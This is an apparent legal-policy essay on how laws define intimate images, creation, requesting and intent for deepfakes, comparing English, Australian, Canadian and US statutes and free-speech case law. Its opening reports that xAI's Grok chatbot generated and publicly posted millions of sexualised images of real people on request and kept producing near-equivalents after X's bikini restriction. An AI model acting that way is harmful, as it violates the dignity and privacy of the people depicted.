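A definition that covers every way of making an image can still be too narrow about what the image shows. "Any image, however made, of a naked person" covers the output of future software, but not a picture of the same person in a bikini. In early 2026, users of one chatbot made so many pictures of real people in bikinis and underwear that governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations.

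### Three million images in eleven days

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress the people in real photographs or put them in bikinis, and it posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

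In March, Minnesota legislators were considering a ban on nudification tools. RAINN, an anti-sexual-violence organisation, told them that one site's AI tool had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

That estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It used an AI tool to classify a random sample of 20,000 Grok images and found that 12,995 were sexualised. The CCDH then applied that proportion to a total of 4.6 million images to get 3,002,712, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

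The CCDH counted a photorealistic picture as sexualised if it showed sexual poses, sexual fluids or a person in "underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing". Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the CCDH did not look at users' prompts. The total therefore includes pictures of imaginary people and pictures that users requested of themselves. It is good evidence of how much sexualised material Grok produced, but it doesn't show how many of the images a particular bill would have prohibited.

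Other counts also combine bikinis with nudity, which most intimate-image statutes treat very differently. Conger and her colleagues at the New York Times estimated that, over a slightly shorter period, at least 1.8 million images showed sexualised women. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, found that 55 per cent of the Grok images with people in them showed someone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini.

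### Lists of body parts

The simplest way to define an intimate image is to list what it must show. US federal law lists uncovered genitals, the pubic area, the anus and women's nipples, along with sexually explicit conduct and some images involving sexual fluids. In CyberScoop's *Elon Musk is playing with fire*, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, says that a nude may therefore be covered but "someone in a bikini may not be."

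The TAKE IT DOWN Act's ban on digital forgeries applies only to intimate visual depictions, so the article is wrong to suggest that women shown in bikinis could rely on it instead. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University told Salon (2026) that many of the skimpy bikini pictures could be illegal. Her view is most plausible for the transparent bikinis that Engadget mentions, although a defendant would argue that transparent cloth is still a covering.

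For children, US courts look beyond the list and use a set of factors called the *Dost* test to decide whether a picture is sexually exploitative even though the child is not nude. *Ten Ways Policymakers Should Respond to the Grok Bikini Fiasco* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, recommends harassment and cyberstalking laws for pictures of adults that fall below the federal threshold. Those laws may work against a man who repeatedly targets one woman, but they are much less suited to a single chatbot request.

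England's list is longer. Under the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, a person is in an "intimate state" if the image shows all or part of their exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts. These count as exposed when only underwear covers them or when they are visible through wet or transparent clothing. They also count as exposed if something other than clothing hides an area about the size of underwear. The Act gives digital alteration as an example, so putting a black bar over a nude doesn't avoid liability. The definition excludes anything "of a kind ordinarily seen in public", except breastfeeding.

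The New Statesman (2026) concluded that Grok's underwear pictures could be unlawful in England but that its bikini pictures were not, unless the scene was clearly sexual. Two garments that cover the same skin can therefore produce opposite results. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, had proposed a test that did not depend on the garment. Its recommendations, reproduced on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2022), would have covered images that show someone "similarly or more exposed" than in underwear.

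A prosecutor might argue that a bikini drawn by software is a digital alteration and not clothing, since the woman never wore it. Even if a court accepted this, the exclusion would probably still protect the accused, because people ordinarily see bikinis in public. The exclusion makes sense for a holiday photograph, because the woman chose to be seen that way, but much less sense when a stranger made that choice for her.

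After Jess Asato, a British MP, criticised the spread of deepfake pornography, users had Grok make pictures of her in a bikini. She sued xAI for misuse of private information, relying on the Data Protection Act, according to the Associated Press article *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company over fake Grok* (2026). That claim does not depend on which parts of her body the pictures showed.

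Lists also tend to grow. The Law Commission's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022) notes that England's offence of upskirting, or photographing under someone's clothes, covers genitals and buttocks but not breasts. In 2022 Parliament added a separate offence of recording someone breastfeeding. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds the sharing of a "semen-defaced image", which can show a fully clothed person, although this offence did not take effect when the Act passed. Each offence covers a real abuse, but a user of an image generator can easily think of another degrading scene that isn't on the list.

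### Tests of context

A legislature can instead define an intimate image by the situation it shows. England's older voyeurism offence covered recording someone doing a "private act" in a place where they would reasonably expect privacy. This test missed upskirting because victims were often in public and not doing anything private.

Singapore defines intimate images by combining a list with a test of context. The Ministry of Law's *Intimate image abuse* explains that an intimate image shows either a person's genital or anal region or a woman's breasts, bare or in underwear, or a person doing a private act. Private acts include showering, using a toilet, and sexual acts not ordinarily done in public, if the person has a reasonable expectation of privacy. In the ministry's example, someone in an open shower at a swimming pool can't expect that nobody nearby will see them, but can still expect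 that nobody will film them and put the recording online.

The private-act test covers pictures that a list of body parts misses, such as one of someone on a toilet with no listed part visible. The list covers upskirting even when the victim isn't doing anything private. Singapore's definition also includes generated images, and an expectation of privacy is as awkward to apply to them as it was in *MSK*.

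A catalogue photo of a model in lingerie meets Singapore's definition because she is in underwear. The ministry explains that sharing it may still not be abuse, because the sharing must also be likely to cause harassment, alarm, distress or humiliation. This requirement sensibly narrows an over-inclusive list, but it can't add images that the list leaves out. A Grok picture of a woman standing in a bikini may cause her great distress and still fall outside the definition, because a bikini is not underwear and standing is not a private act.

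X had a similar difficulty with its own rule. In mid-January it said it would no longer let anyone prompt Grok's account for pictures of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Conger and her colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

### "Nearly nude" in Canada

The first published version of Canada's Bill C-16 did not extend the intimate-image offence to pictures of "nearly nude" people. A Commons committee added those words. According to Narcity's *MPs amend bill to include 'nearly nude' deepfakes*, the amendment's supporters wanted to prevent a "small technicality" from excluding images the law was meant to cover. Rhéal Fortin, a Bloc Québécois MP, objected that the phrase was not specific enough.

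The Act, as published by the Government of Canada, still uses the phrase "nearly nude". An authentic image qualifies if the person "is nearly nude", and a synthetic one qualifies if the person is depicted "as nearly nude". Parliament defined "sexual organs" in the section but not "nearly nude".

Civil cases suggest how courts might read "nearly nude". *Intimate Image Abuse in the Age of Deepfakes* (Marck, 2026) describes a 2022 Manitoba case in which 16 of 21 pictures failed the province's definition, although they showed the plaintiff undressing or in her underwear and she had expected privacy. Manitoba has since added "nearly nude" to its statute. In British Columbia, whose statute already had the phrase, a tribunal held in 2024 that a person pictured in underwear "not more revealing than many swimsuits" was nearly nude, because any viewer would recognise "a sexualized and private moment".

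On that reading, "nearly nude" is partly a test of context. A Grok picture of a woman in a bikini would probably qualify if she were on a bed, but probably not if she were on a beach. Fortin's objection therefore has some force, because people can't easily tell in advance how a judge will see a scene, and a criminal court doesn't have to follow a civil tribunal. But more exact wording would have to name garments or measure skin, and England's rules on underwear show the problems with that approach. The amendment came too late to cover the pictures made in January.

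Noah Feldman, a law professor, argues in *Grok Fakes Are Digital Assault. Make Them a Crime* (2026) that Congress should prohibit any misappropriation of a person's likeness, largely regardless of what the image shows. That would cover every bikini picture of a real person made without permission. It would also cover a fake of a president riding a dinosaur, so the law would need exceptions drafted at least as carefully as a definition of "intimate".

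### Whose picture is it?

A statute must also connect the image to the person who complains about it. An image *depicts* someone if it is a picture of them, even if nobody else can tell. Someone is *identifiable* if other people can recognise them from the image or from information connected with it.

An authentic image can depict a person without making them identifiable. Marck describes a British Columbia case in which a tribunal awarded damages over a close-up of the applicant's groin and upper thigh, although nobody could have identified the applicant from the image. A rule requiring identifiability would have denied the applicant a remedy until someone attached a name to the picture, and by then the worst harm might already have happened.

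When a real woman's face is put on a generated body, her friends recognise her at once, but the body isn't hers. That difficulty arose in *NK*, and Canada's words "depicted as" now remove it. For synthetic images, identifiability is useful because nothing else separates a fake of a real woman from a picture of an imaginary one.

Suppose someone generates a nude image with the face turned away and posts it with a classmate's name. Laws like those of Illinois and Minnesota accept identification from information displayed with the image, which helps the classmate show that she is identifiable. She may still have to show that the picture is of her, which is harder when only the caption connects it to her. Canada's new paragraph requires a representation that "shows an identifiable person", and a defendant could argue that this picture shows nobody in particular.

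New South Wales handles this case better. Its 2025 amendments cover a "simulated person", whom Criminal Defence Lawyers Australia describes as someone depicted in digitally generated material that meets one of two tests. The material may "expressly" purport to be a genuine depiction of an identifiable real person, for example in a caption. Or it may resemble a real person so closely that a reasonable person who knew them would think it likely to be genuine. The second test prevents a defendant from claiming that the likeness is a coincidence. It is also rightly based on the view of someone who knows the person, since strangers would not recognise most victims.

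If someone instead opens an account in the classmate's name and posts the picture without comment, the account implies that the picture is of her, but a court might not consider that an express claim. A drafter who wants account names to count should mention them in the statute. Even then, the New South Wales wording would not cover an authentic nude of a stranger posted under the classmate's name, because nobody generated it digitally.

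### Marck's proposal for Alberta

Alberta's 2017 civil statute covers only a "visual recording", the term that failed in the Nova Scotia prosecution. Marck proposes replacing the statute's single definition with two, much as Manitoba has done.

A "personal intimate image" would be a recording of someone who is nude, nearly nude, exposing listed body parts or engaged in explicit sexual activity, "whether or not the person is identifiable". The person would need to have a reasonable expectation of privacy. A "fake intimate image" would have to depict an identifiable person falsely but "in a reasonably convincing manner". Its definition would replace the privacy requirement with Manitoba's test of reasonable suspicion that the person would not consent.

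The division is sound because each requirement applies only where it makes sense. Marck would also let applicants prove that an authentic image depicts them regardless of what an observer would perceive, since people can recognise their own bodies when nobody else can. But applicants can be wrong. In another British Columbia case, an applicant thought she recognised herself by a birthmark that the tribunal couldn't find in the picture. A tribunal would still need some evidence beyond the applicant's belief.

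Marck's draft clause contains one serious slip. In her argument, Marck describes a fake intimate image as a "visual representation", but her clause defines it as "a visual recording that is created" with software, AI or other technological means. A judge would probably read the clause generously, since it would otherwise achieve very little, but defendants in Alberta could still repeat the argument that succeeded in Nova Scotia.

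### Voices, interactive characters and text

Every definition discussed so far requires something visible. A cloned voice in a fake sexual audio recording is not a photograph, a visual depiction or a visual representation, so a statute limited to those terms doesn't cover it, however recognisable the voice is.

New South Wales law had narrower gaps before its 2025 amendments. Gotsis (2025), in *Sexually explicit deepfakes and the criminal law in NSW*, a research paper for the state's parliament, found that the law did not prohibit making a sexual deepfake of an adult for one's own gratification. The law also might not have covered showing a deepfake to someone in person, or threatening to, if software had generated the image from scratch. The legislature closed these gaps and added "intimate audio material", meaning audio that is sexual or relates to a private act, whether real, altered or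 simulated.

The image and audio definitions both require circumstances in which a reasonable person would expect privacy. This requirement is even harder to apply to a simulated voice than to a synthetic picture, because sound often reveals little about where people are.

Interactive characters are harder still. A chatbot might use a real woman's face and voice to act out whatever sexual scene a user requests. Its output seems to fit the New South Wales categories of image and audio, but the character must also count as a simulated person. If its operator labels it an AI imitation, it does not purport to be genuine, and someone who knows the woman would not think it likely to be genuine either. The tests therefore work much less well for an open imitation than for a fake that someone might pass off as real.

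The New South Wales offences do not cover text. The official definitions of "deepfake" that Gotsis collected differ on whether to include it. Australia's national science agency does, while the country's online-safety regulator mentions only photographs, video and sound. There is good reason to leave text out, because a rule against sexual writing about real people would affect novels, memoirs and court reporting. But if the same chatbot reads its text aloud in a convincing copy of the woman's voice, the words could become intimate audio material.

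## Defining the conduct and the state of mind

New South Wales introduced its intimate-image offences in 2017, the year the word "deepfake" appeared. Its definition of an image was unusually broad for the time and covered a picture "altered to appear to show a person's private parts". But the offence of making an intimate image applied only to someone who recorded one, and the legislature defined "record" as "record, take or capture". The offence therefore did not cover privately made fakes because, as Gotsis points out, people alter or create synthetic images rather than record them. The state closed this gap in 2025.

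A statute's verbs can become outdated as easily as its nouns, and so can its assumptions about an offender's motives. Some elements of an offence define the wrong itself. Lack of consent is one, because a woman who agrees to the publication of her picture generally has no complaint. Other elements only describe how people usually committed the wrong when the legislature acted. Drafters find it hard to tell the two kinds apart because nearly every case known at the time contains both. They can test an element by imagining a case without it and asking whether the victim would have less to complain about.

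### Who made the image?

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates a new English offence of taking an intimate photograph, or recording an intimate film, without consent. It is written for cases where the offender operates the camera. Suppose a woman photographs herself and sends the picture through an app that shows it for ten seconds. If the recipient saves a screenshot, he has a permanent intimate image that she did not agree to give him, but she took the photograph.

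Parliament dealt with this by adding a separate offence of copying an image that someone has shared temporarily. The offence requires that the victim shared the image with the accused in a way that let him view it only for a limited time and did not let him send it to anyone else. He must then have made a copy that he could view at other times, without her consent or a reasonable belief that she consented.

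The wrong here is copying the picture without consent, but most of the offence's other conditions describe how certain messaging apps worked in 2026. If an app deletes pictures after a day but lets people forward them in the meantime, the offence does not apply. It also does not apply if the woman sends the picture to a friend, who shows it to the man who copies it, because she did not share it with him. The conditions do give people clear notice that they may keep a picture sent in the ordinary way. Parliament could have given much the same notice with a test of whether the sender had made clear that the picture was temporary, which would not depend on an app's features.

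Generative AI makes it harder to decide who created an image, because the user only describes the picture and the software makes it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a person in England and Wales commits an offence if he or she "intentionally creates" a synthetic intimate image of an adult without the adult's consent or a reasonable belief that the adult consents. A court would probably treat the user as the creator, much as it would treat someone who presses a shutter as the photographer. The defence could reply that typing a request to a company's chatbot is more like commissioning a painting. Australian federal law avoids most of this argument because its test is whether the accused was "responsible for" the creation or alteration.

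England also makes it an offence to ask someone to make a synthetic intimate image. The offence applies whether or not anyone makes the image and wherever in the world that person is. Accepting an offer counts as a request, and so does asking for a particular detail in an image that someone else has ordered.

However, the Act defines a request as one that the accused directs to "a particular person or persons" or makes available to one or more people. That covers requests on an online forum where men pay each other for fakes. A private prompt to a chatbot doesn't go to a person, unless a court treats it as a request to the company that runs the chatbot. Users' public requests to Grok's account on X fit the definition better, because other people could read them. Prosecutors could usually charge the user with creating the image instead, so the gap may have little practical effect. But Parliament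 assumed that anyone who requested a fake would ask a human being, when people were already asking software for fakes by the time it passed the Act.

### Why laws about sharing missed creation

Early intimate-image laws were mostly about sharing, which made sense for authentic images. A man whose girlfriend sends him a nude picture does nothing wrong until he shows it to someone else. But the woman in a synthetic image has usually agreed to nothing, so any wrong to her may begin when someone makes the image. The word "distributes" can therefore identify the wrongful act in a law on authentic images, but be merely a holdover from earlier statutes in a law on synthetic ones.

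Legislators could overlook the private creation of intimate deepfakes while it was difficult. According to research that Gotsis cites, the first deepfakes took weeks or months to make. By 2023, a user could turn one clear picture of a face into a minute of pornographic video in less than 25 minutes, at no cost. Newer tools produce still images in seconds. Someone can now make hundreds of them alone and show them to no one, and a law that covers only distribution does not apply.

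When Australia's federal Parliament legislated in 2024, it knew that its offences would not cover creating sexual material without transmitting it. The main offence is using a carriage service, such as the internet or a phone network, to transmit sexual material of an adult without consent. A second offence, with a higher maximum penalty, applies if the person who transmitted the material was also responsible for creating or altering it. Many witnesses told a Senate committee that creation should be an offence in its own right. The Attorney-General's Department replied that federal laws had to stay within constitutional limits and that the states usually dealt with offences covering creation alone. Parliament deliberately included the words "carriage service", which don't describe the wrong itself, to connect the offence to a subject on which it can legislate.

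Victoria had already filled the gap in 2022 by defining "produce" to include digitally creating an image. The table compares maximum prison terms, using figures from Gotsis, Bailie and the English Act. A dash means the provisions in these sources include no separate offence.

| | Creating | Requesting, acquiring or keeping |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 6 months | Requesting: 6 months |
| South Korea | 7 years | Possessing, buying, saving or watching: 3 years |
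| Victoria | 3 years | – |
| New South Wales, since 2025 | 3 years | – |
| Federal Australia | Raises the maximum for transmitting from 6 years to 7 | – |

The maximum sentence in England will rise to 51 weeks if the government brings a long-delayed sentencing provision into force. Only magistrates can try the creation and requesting offences, and prosecutors must normally start such cases within six months of the offence. A victim may not discover a privately made image for years, so Parliament extended the limit to three years, provided prosecutors act within six months of learning of sufficient evidence.

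Under the Act, someone who modifies an existing photograph "creates" an intimate image only if the result shows a person or an intimate detail that the original did not. Digitally removing a dress therefore counts as creation, while brightening an authentic nude does not.

These offences did not take effect when the Act passed. On 15 January 2026, the justice minister Alex Davies-Jones told a parliamentary committee that they would begin on 6 February (*Commencement of Offences Relating to the Creation of Deepfake Intimate Images*). Someone who used Grok to make a convincing nude in January therefore did not commit the new offence.

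South Korea's law reaches furthest beyond the maker, covering people who only possess or watch a fake. A possession offence helps when police find a fake on someone's laptop and cannot prove who made it. A three-year sentence for watching is harder to justify, since it can apply to a person who neither made nor asked for the image. Bailie describes a narrower offence in Florida, possessing an altered sexual image with intent to "maliciously promote" it, which leaves out anyone who keeps a fake for private use.

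### Threats

A threat to publish a nude picture used to be credible mainly when the person making it had one. Image generators now make the threat credible against almost anyone whose face is online. Threats already accounted for about a quarter of the 2,263 intimate-image charges that New South Wales prosecutors proved between October 2017 and the end of 2024, according to Gotsis. Four in five of the proven threats involved domestic violence.

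The *Online Safety Act 2023* makes it an offence in England and Wales to threaten to share an intimate image if the person making the threat intends the victim, or someone who knows the victim, to fear that he will do it, or is reckless about causing that fear. This mental element reflects what is wrong with the conduct, because much of the harm of a threat is the fear it causes the victim.

The English offence covers threats to share an intimate image. If a man tells a colleague that he will make a nude image of her but says nothing about showing it to anyone, a court might have to infer a threat to share the image from his threat to make it. New South Wales now also covers threats to alter a person's image. The maximum sentence is three years, the same as Victoria's for threatening to distribute an image. The federal Australian deepfake offences do not mention threats. Prosecutors can sometimes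 use an older offence of menacing or harassing someone through a carriage service, but not when the offender makes the threat in person.

### The first federal prosecution in Australia

William Yeates, an Adelaide law student, was the first person prosecuted under the 2024 federal offences. He was eighteen when he took pictures from a teenager's social media accounts, including her school graduation photograph, and turned them into sexual images and videos. He posted them on X and a pornographic website. Tech Times UK's *Man Who Used AI to Turn Teen Girl's Graduation Photo Into Pornography* (2026) reports that her full name and school appeared with the altered videos. He began offending in October 2024, the month after the law took effect.

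Yeates pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of creating sexual material that he transmitted without consent, two of using a carriage service to harass or offend, and one of making personal data available. The prosecutor asked for "some actual custody" at a hearing in September, according to Mamamia's *'I was not yours to expose.' A 19-year-old's powerful words* (2026).

On 27 October, Judge Anne Barnett sentenced him to two years and three months in prison but suspended the whole term on a three-year, $500 good behaviour bond. The Queenslander's *'Degrading': deepfake porn offender spared time in jail* (2026) reports that she considered the offending particularly serious because the material could reach a very large audience and stay online indefinitely. She weighed this against his youth, guilty plea, remorse, treatment, mental health diagnoses and clean record. She also ordered him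 to pay the victim's medical expenses and forfeit his phone and laptop.

Two of the charges concerned creating the material, but federal law covered that conduct only because the defendant also transmitted it. Because he pleaded guilty, no judge had to decide how broadly to interpret the words about creating or altering material.

Reports of the judge's view of the offender's motives seem to conflict. IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026) reports in its headline that she found "no malicious motive". Tech Times UK quotes her as saying that the offending involved using online platforms "to humiliate, degrade and harass the victim". She may have meant that he degraded the victim without acting out of malice, since she also said he was obsessed with the victim and irrationally believed they were in a relationship.

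The distinction did not affect his guilt, because the federal offence depends on consent. Under a statute that required intent to cause distress, his lawyers could have based a defence on that delusion, even though the victim would have suffered the same harm.

### Intent to cause distress

England's 2015 offence required an intent to cause the victim distress. This fitted the vengeful former partner, whom the press had presented as the typical offender, but not a man who shared a picture to impress his friends or to earn money. The requirement described the wrong poorly, because a woman whose picture is circulating has just as much to complain about if the man who shared it was not thinking of her at all.

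Parliament replaced the offence from 31 January 2024. Reeds' *revenge porn solicitor*, a law firm page, explains that prosecutors no longer have to prove an intention to cause distress for the basic offence. They must show that the accused intentionally shared the image without the consent of the person shown, and without reasonably believing that the person consented. The offence is now more serious if the accused intended to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or shared the image for sexual gratification.

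The new offence of taking an intimate photograph follows the same pattern. The basic form carries the short maximum sentence for summary offences, and either of those purposes raises the maximum to two years. If prosecutors fail to prove either purpose, the court can still convict on the basic offence. This is a good use of motive because a mistaken assumption about why people offend affects the sentence but does not lead to an acquittal.

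Under a consent-based offence, the parties dispute what the accused believed about consent instead of his motive. For the creation offence, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* requires courts to consider all the circumstances when judging whether a belief in consent was reasonable, including any steps the accused took to find out, so a man who never asked will find it difficult to rely on such a belief.

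Removing the purpose requirement widens an offence, so legislatures often add another limit. In England, a person accused of creating an image has a defence if they prove a reasonable excuse. The Act does not define the phrase but requires the government to review within two years how the defence works. In Victoria, making or distributing an image is an offence only if doing so is contrary to community standards of acceptable conduct. Neither limit assumes a particular kind of offender, so both should adapt to new situations, but they are less clear than a purpose requirement about what people may do.

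Ireland's offence of distributing intimate images keeps a link to harm, but Bailie reports that it covers people who are reckless about causing harm as well as those who intend it. That would catch most men who share pictures for amusement, since the risk of harm is obvious. The recklessness test works less well for private creation, because someone who plans never to show the image can say that he saw no risk.

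### Should private creation be a crime?

McGlynn and Toparlak (2024), in *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, argue that making such an image is wrong even if nobody else sees it. The maker decides how a real woman appears, speaks and behaves in a sexual scene, when that should be her decision. They call this "the new voyeurism". Most legal systems punish a man who secretly films a woman undressing whether or not he shares the film, and in their view software has given him an easier way to get the same thing.

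They also argue that "the image is the threat", because a woman who learns that a colleague has made a fake of her knows that he or a hacker could publish it in a moment. They add that a creation offence would show people that the conduct is unacceptable, and would make it clearer to search engines and payment companies that websites offering such images have no lawful purpose.

The main objection is that these laws punish private acts that harm no one. If a man makes an image, looks at it alone and deletes it, the woman may never know. Graham (2025), in *Fake Images, Real Harm*, sets out the principle behind the objection, John Stuart Mill's rule that the state may restrict a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others. On this view, the image is little different from a sexual fantasy, which nobody proposes to prosecute.

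McGlynn and Toparlak reply that, unlike a fantasy in someone's head, an image is a file that can get out through malice, accident or hacking. They also question why a man's interest in a fantasy should outweigh a woman's interest in her autonomy, privacy and dignity.

The comparison with voyeurism shows that an undiscovered wrong can still count, since few people think a hidden camera is harmless as long as it stays hidden. But the comparison is inexact, because a voyeur sees something true that the woman chose to keep private, while the maker of a fake learns nothing about her body. He takes away her control over how others portray her, but so does someone who makes a private sketch of a real person or writes an erotic story about one. Most people would not want the police to investigate the sketch or the story.

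The point about files is therefore the more important one, because a convincing image can do far more damage than a sketch if it leaks. It also suggests that an offence based largely on the risk of publication should normally carry a lower penalty than publication itself. England's six months fits this reasoning, but South Korea's seven years for creation is much harder to defend on that basis.

England's new laws treat taking a real sexual image as worse than forging one. Once the taking offence is in force, a man who secretly photographs a naked housemate for sexual gratification will face up to two years in prison, compared with up to six months for making a convincing fake of her for the same purpose. McGlynn and Toparlak would presumably object, since they think people are wrong to assume that taking the image is worse.

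Evidence about harm does not settle the dispute. Graham cites a survey of 6,000 people in Britain, Australia and New Zealand in which 14 per cent said that someone had created or shared an intimate deepfake of them without consent. The figure suggests that the problem is common, but it combines creation with sharing and leaves out people who never found out that a deepfake of them existed.

Graham also draws on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who thought preventing harm was a good reason for a criminal law if there was probably no other means that would work as well without greater drawbacks. Civil law is a weak alternative here, because a woman cannot sue over an image she does not know about. Police may find such an image when they search a phone for another reason, and a creation offence lets them act before anyone publishes it. The same offence would apply to a fifteen-year-old who makes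 one image of an adult teacher and deletes it in shame. England's law largely leaves the decision to charge him to prosecutors.

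## How free-speech review limits broad definitions

English courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so a broad English offence stays in force while prosecutors decide whom to charge. US courts, by contrast, can strike down a whole statute if it restricts too much speech protected by the First Amendment, which covers pictures as well as words, including sexual pictures that are not obscene. A US court may therefore refuse to uphold a definition broad enough to cover future technology.

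### The tests courts apply

A few categories of speech get little or no protection, including obscenity, defamation, fraud and sexual images of real children. For all other speech, the test courts apply depends on whether the law is content-based, meaning that it restricts speech because of its subject or message. A content-based law faces strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would do so. A content-neutral law, such as a limit on loudspeakers at night, faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires the law to serve a substantial interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

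A facial challenge attacks the statute itself, regardless of what the defendant did, and normally fails if the statute has any valid application. The overbreadth doctrine relaxes this rule for speech. It lets a court strike down a law that covers a substantial amount of protected speech compared with its legitimate reach. In *People v. Austin*, Justice Neville (2019) explained that defendants can raise overbreadth even if their own conduct is unprotected, because a broad criminal law may deter other people from speaking lawfully. Courts call the doctrine "strong medicine" and look for a narrower reading of the statute before striking it down.

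### State laws on authentic images

Several courts at first found intimate-image laws too broad. In 2018 a Texas appeals court held that the state's law was overbroad and failed strict scrutiny, as the Texas Court of Appeals (2023) later recounted. In *State v. Casillas* (2019), Judge Larkin struck down Minnesota's law because it did not require an intent to harm and allowed convictions for negligence. An Indiana trial judge followed both decisions and struck down Indiana's law. The highest courts of all three states reversed these rulings. When Justice Massa reviewed the Indiana case in *State v. Katz* (2022), no state's law had been permanently struck down.

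In the Vermont case, a woman had sent nude pictures of herself to Anthony Coon in private Facebook messages. Rebekah VanBuren, who said she was Coon's girlfriend, posted them publicly from his account, according to Justia's *Vermont v. VanBuren*. Prosecutors argued that such pictures were obscene and therefore unprotected. The state's supreme court disagreed, because obscenity law protects unwilling viewers, while Vermont's law protects the person shown. The court also declined to create a new unprotected category for extreme invasions of privacy, since the US Supreme Court had recently refused to create one for depictions of animal cruelty, violent video games or lies.

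Justice Robinson (2019) applied strict scrutiny in *State v. VanBuren* and upheld the law, comparing the offence with uncontroversial bans on disclosing medical and financial records. The court also relied on the law's many limits: a precise definition of nudity, knowledge that the person had not consented, an intent to harm or profit, harm that a reasonable person would suffer, and exceptions for matters of public concern. The court added another limit by excluding pictures that the person shown had already distributed in a way that undermined any expectation of privacy.

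The prosecution failed because of that last limit. The woman and Coon were not in a relationship when she sent the pictures, and the state had no evidence that he had promised to keep them private. The court therefore upheld the dismissal of the charge, although it also upheld the statute. The result was harsh for someone who had used a private messaging service, and it shows that a limit added to protect speech can also exclude a fairly ordinary case of abuse.

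Justice Skoglund dissented from the ruling on the statute. She thought victims should sue instead of relying on criminal prosecution, and that the state should not protect people from "their own folly". The majority disagreed because civil damages also deter speech. Neville gave a more practical answer in the Illinois case, which was that lawsuits are expensive, many offenders are anonymous or have no money, and a court order rarely removes every copy.

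The Illinois defendant, Bethany Austin, had discovered nude pictures that a neighbour sent to her fiancé. After the couple separated, the fiancé told family and friends that she was crazy and no longer did the housework. She replied with a letter giving her side and attached four of the pictures. Neville applied only intermediate scrutiny because the law concerned a purely private matter and depended on how someone obtained and shared a picture. Sharing the same picture with consent was lawful.

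The first reason is unconvincing, because the law applies only to sexual images and a judge has to look at an image to know whether the law covers it. Indiana's Supreme Court called that state's law "plainly a content-based restriction", according to the Free Speech Center's *Ind. Supreme Court rules revenge porn law does not violate First Amendment*. The law review article *When Free Speech and Privacy Collide* recommends the Illinois ruling as a model and considers strict scrutiny a poor fit for these laws. The article may be right in principle, but drafters should expect strict scrutiny because courts in other states have applied it.

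Illinois also shows that a statute can use a broad noun without being overbroad. Its definition of an image ends with "other depiction or portrayal", which is wider than the lists in Colorado and New Jersey. The trial judge had worried that the law's reference to "bondage" would cover news photographs of prisoners and posters of escape artists, and that someone might commit a crime by showing relatives a grandfather's nude sketches of their late grandmother. Neville rejected these examples because the statute, read as a whole, covers only private sexual images and protects living people. The elements on privacy, consent and identity limited the offence without a narrow definition of an image.

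Michael Casillas, the Minnesota defendant, used his former girlfriend's login details to take a sexual video of her from her online storage. He sent it to 44 people and posted it online. In *State v. Casillas*, Justice Hudson (2020) did not decide whether the law was content-based, because it survived strict scrutiny anyway. Hudson also held that a law that passes strict scrutiny cannot be overbroad, so a court need not consider overbreadth separately. This helps prosecutors, but it assumes that the judges have thought of every important way the law might apply. The US Supreme Court has never explained how the two tests fit together.

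In Indiana, Conner Katz secretly filmed his girlfriend during oral sex and sent the video to a former girlfriend. The law that Massa upheld has fewer exceptions than Minnesota's. WomensLaw's *35-45-4-8 Distribution of an intimate image; penalty* lists four, for reports of crime, criminal investigations, court orders and password-protected backups. But the law applied only if the accused had received the picture directly from the person shown or had taken it in that person's presence. Indiana's lawyers stressed that it therefore did not cover third parties who passed a picture on.

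In Texas, the main problem was applying the law to third parties. In *Ex Parte Jordan Jones* (2021), the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals treated a partner who posts a couple's private pictures as the easy case and a person outside the couple as the harder one. The court upheld the law, and Judge Yeary (2021) agreed that it was valid if "properly construed". But the court did not publish its opinion as a precedent, so another appeals court had to reconsider the question that November. That court upheld the law on a narrow reading, according to TDCAA (2021), the Texas prosecutors' association. The accused must have obtained the picture in circumstances where the person shown could expect privacy, and must have known of or consciously ignored a substantial risk that the person did not consent.

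The table compares the other four laws as their courts described or applied them.

| State | Level of scrutiny | Where the picture must come from | Intent to harm required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | Strict | A setting where the person could expect privacy, with no later sharing that undermined it | Yes, or intent to profit |
| Illinois | Intermediate | Circumstances showing that it was to remain private | No |
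| Minnesota | Strict | Circumstances where the person could expect privacy | No |
| Indiana | Strict | The person shown, or a recording in that person's presence | No |

Only Vermont's law required a bad motive, and Robinson expressly left open whether the law in that case needed one. Legislatures can therefore leave out intent to cause distress, as England did, without making a law unconstitutional for that reason alone. But all five laws, including the Texas law as the later court read it, required a picture with a private source, which synthetic images usually lack.

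### The Supreme Court and "appears to be"

The Supreme Court considered computer-made sexual images long before deepfakes. The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 extended the federal ban on sexual images of children to any picture that "appears to be" of a minor in a sexual scene. A trade association for the adult entertainment industry challenged the law, and the Court struck down that wording in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002).

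Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the Court, held that the ban was overbroad because it covered images that involved no real child. It could also have applied to serious films in which adult actors played teenagers, such as *Traffic* and *American Beauty*. Earlier cases had allowed bans on sexual images of children mainly because making them involved abusing a child, and an entirely computer-generated picture recorded no such crime. The government argued that it needed the ban because offenders could claim that real pictures were fake, but Kennedy replied that it could not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech.

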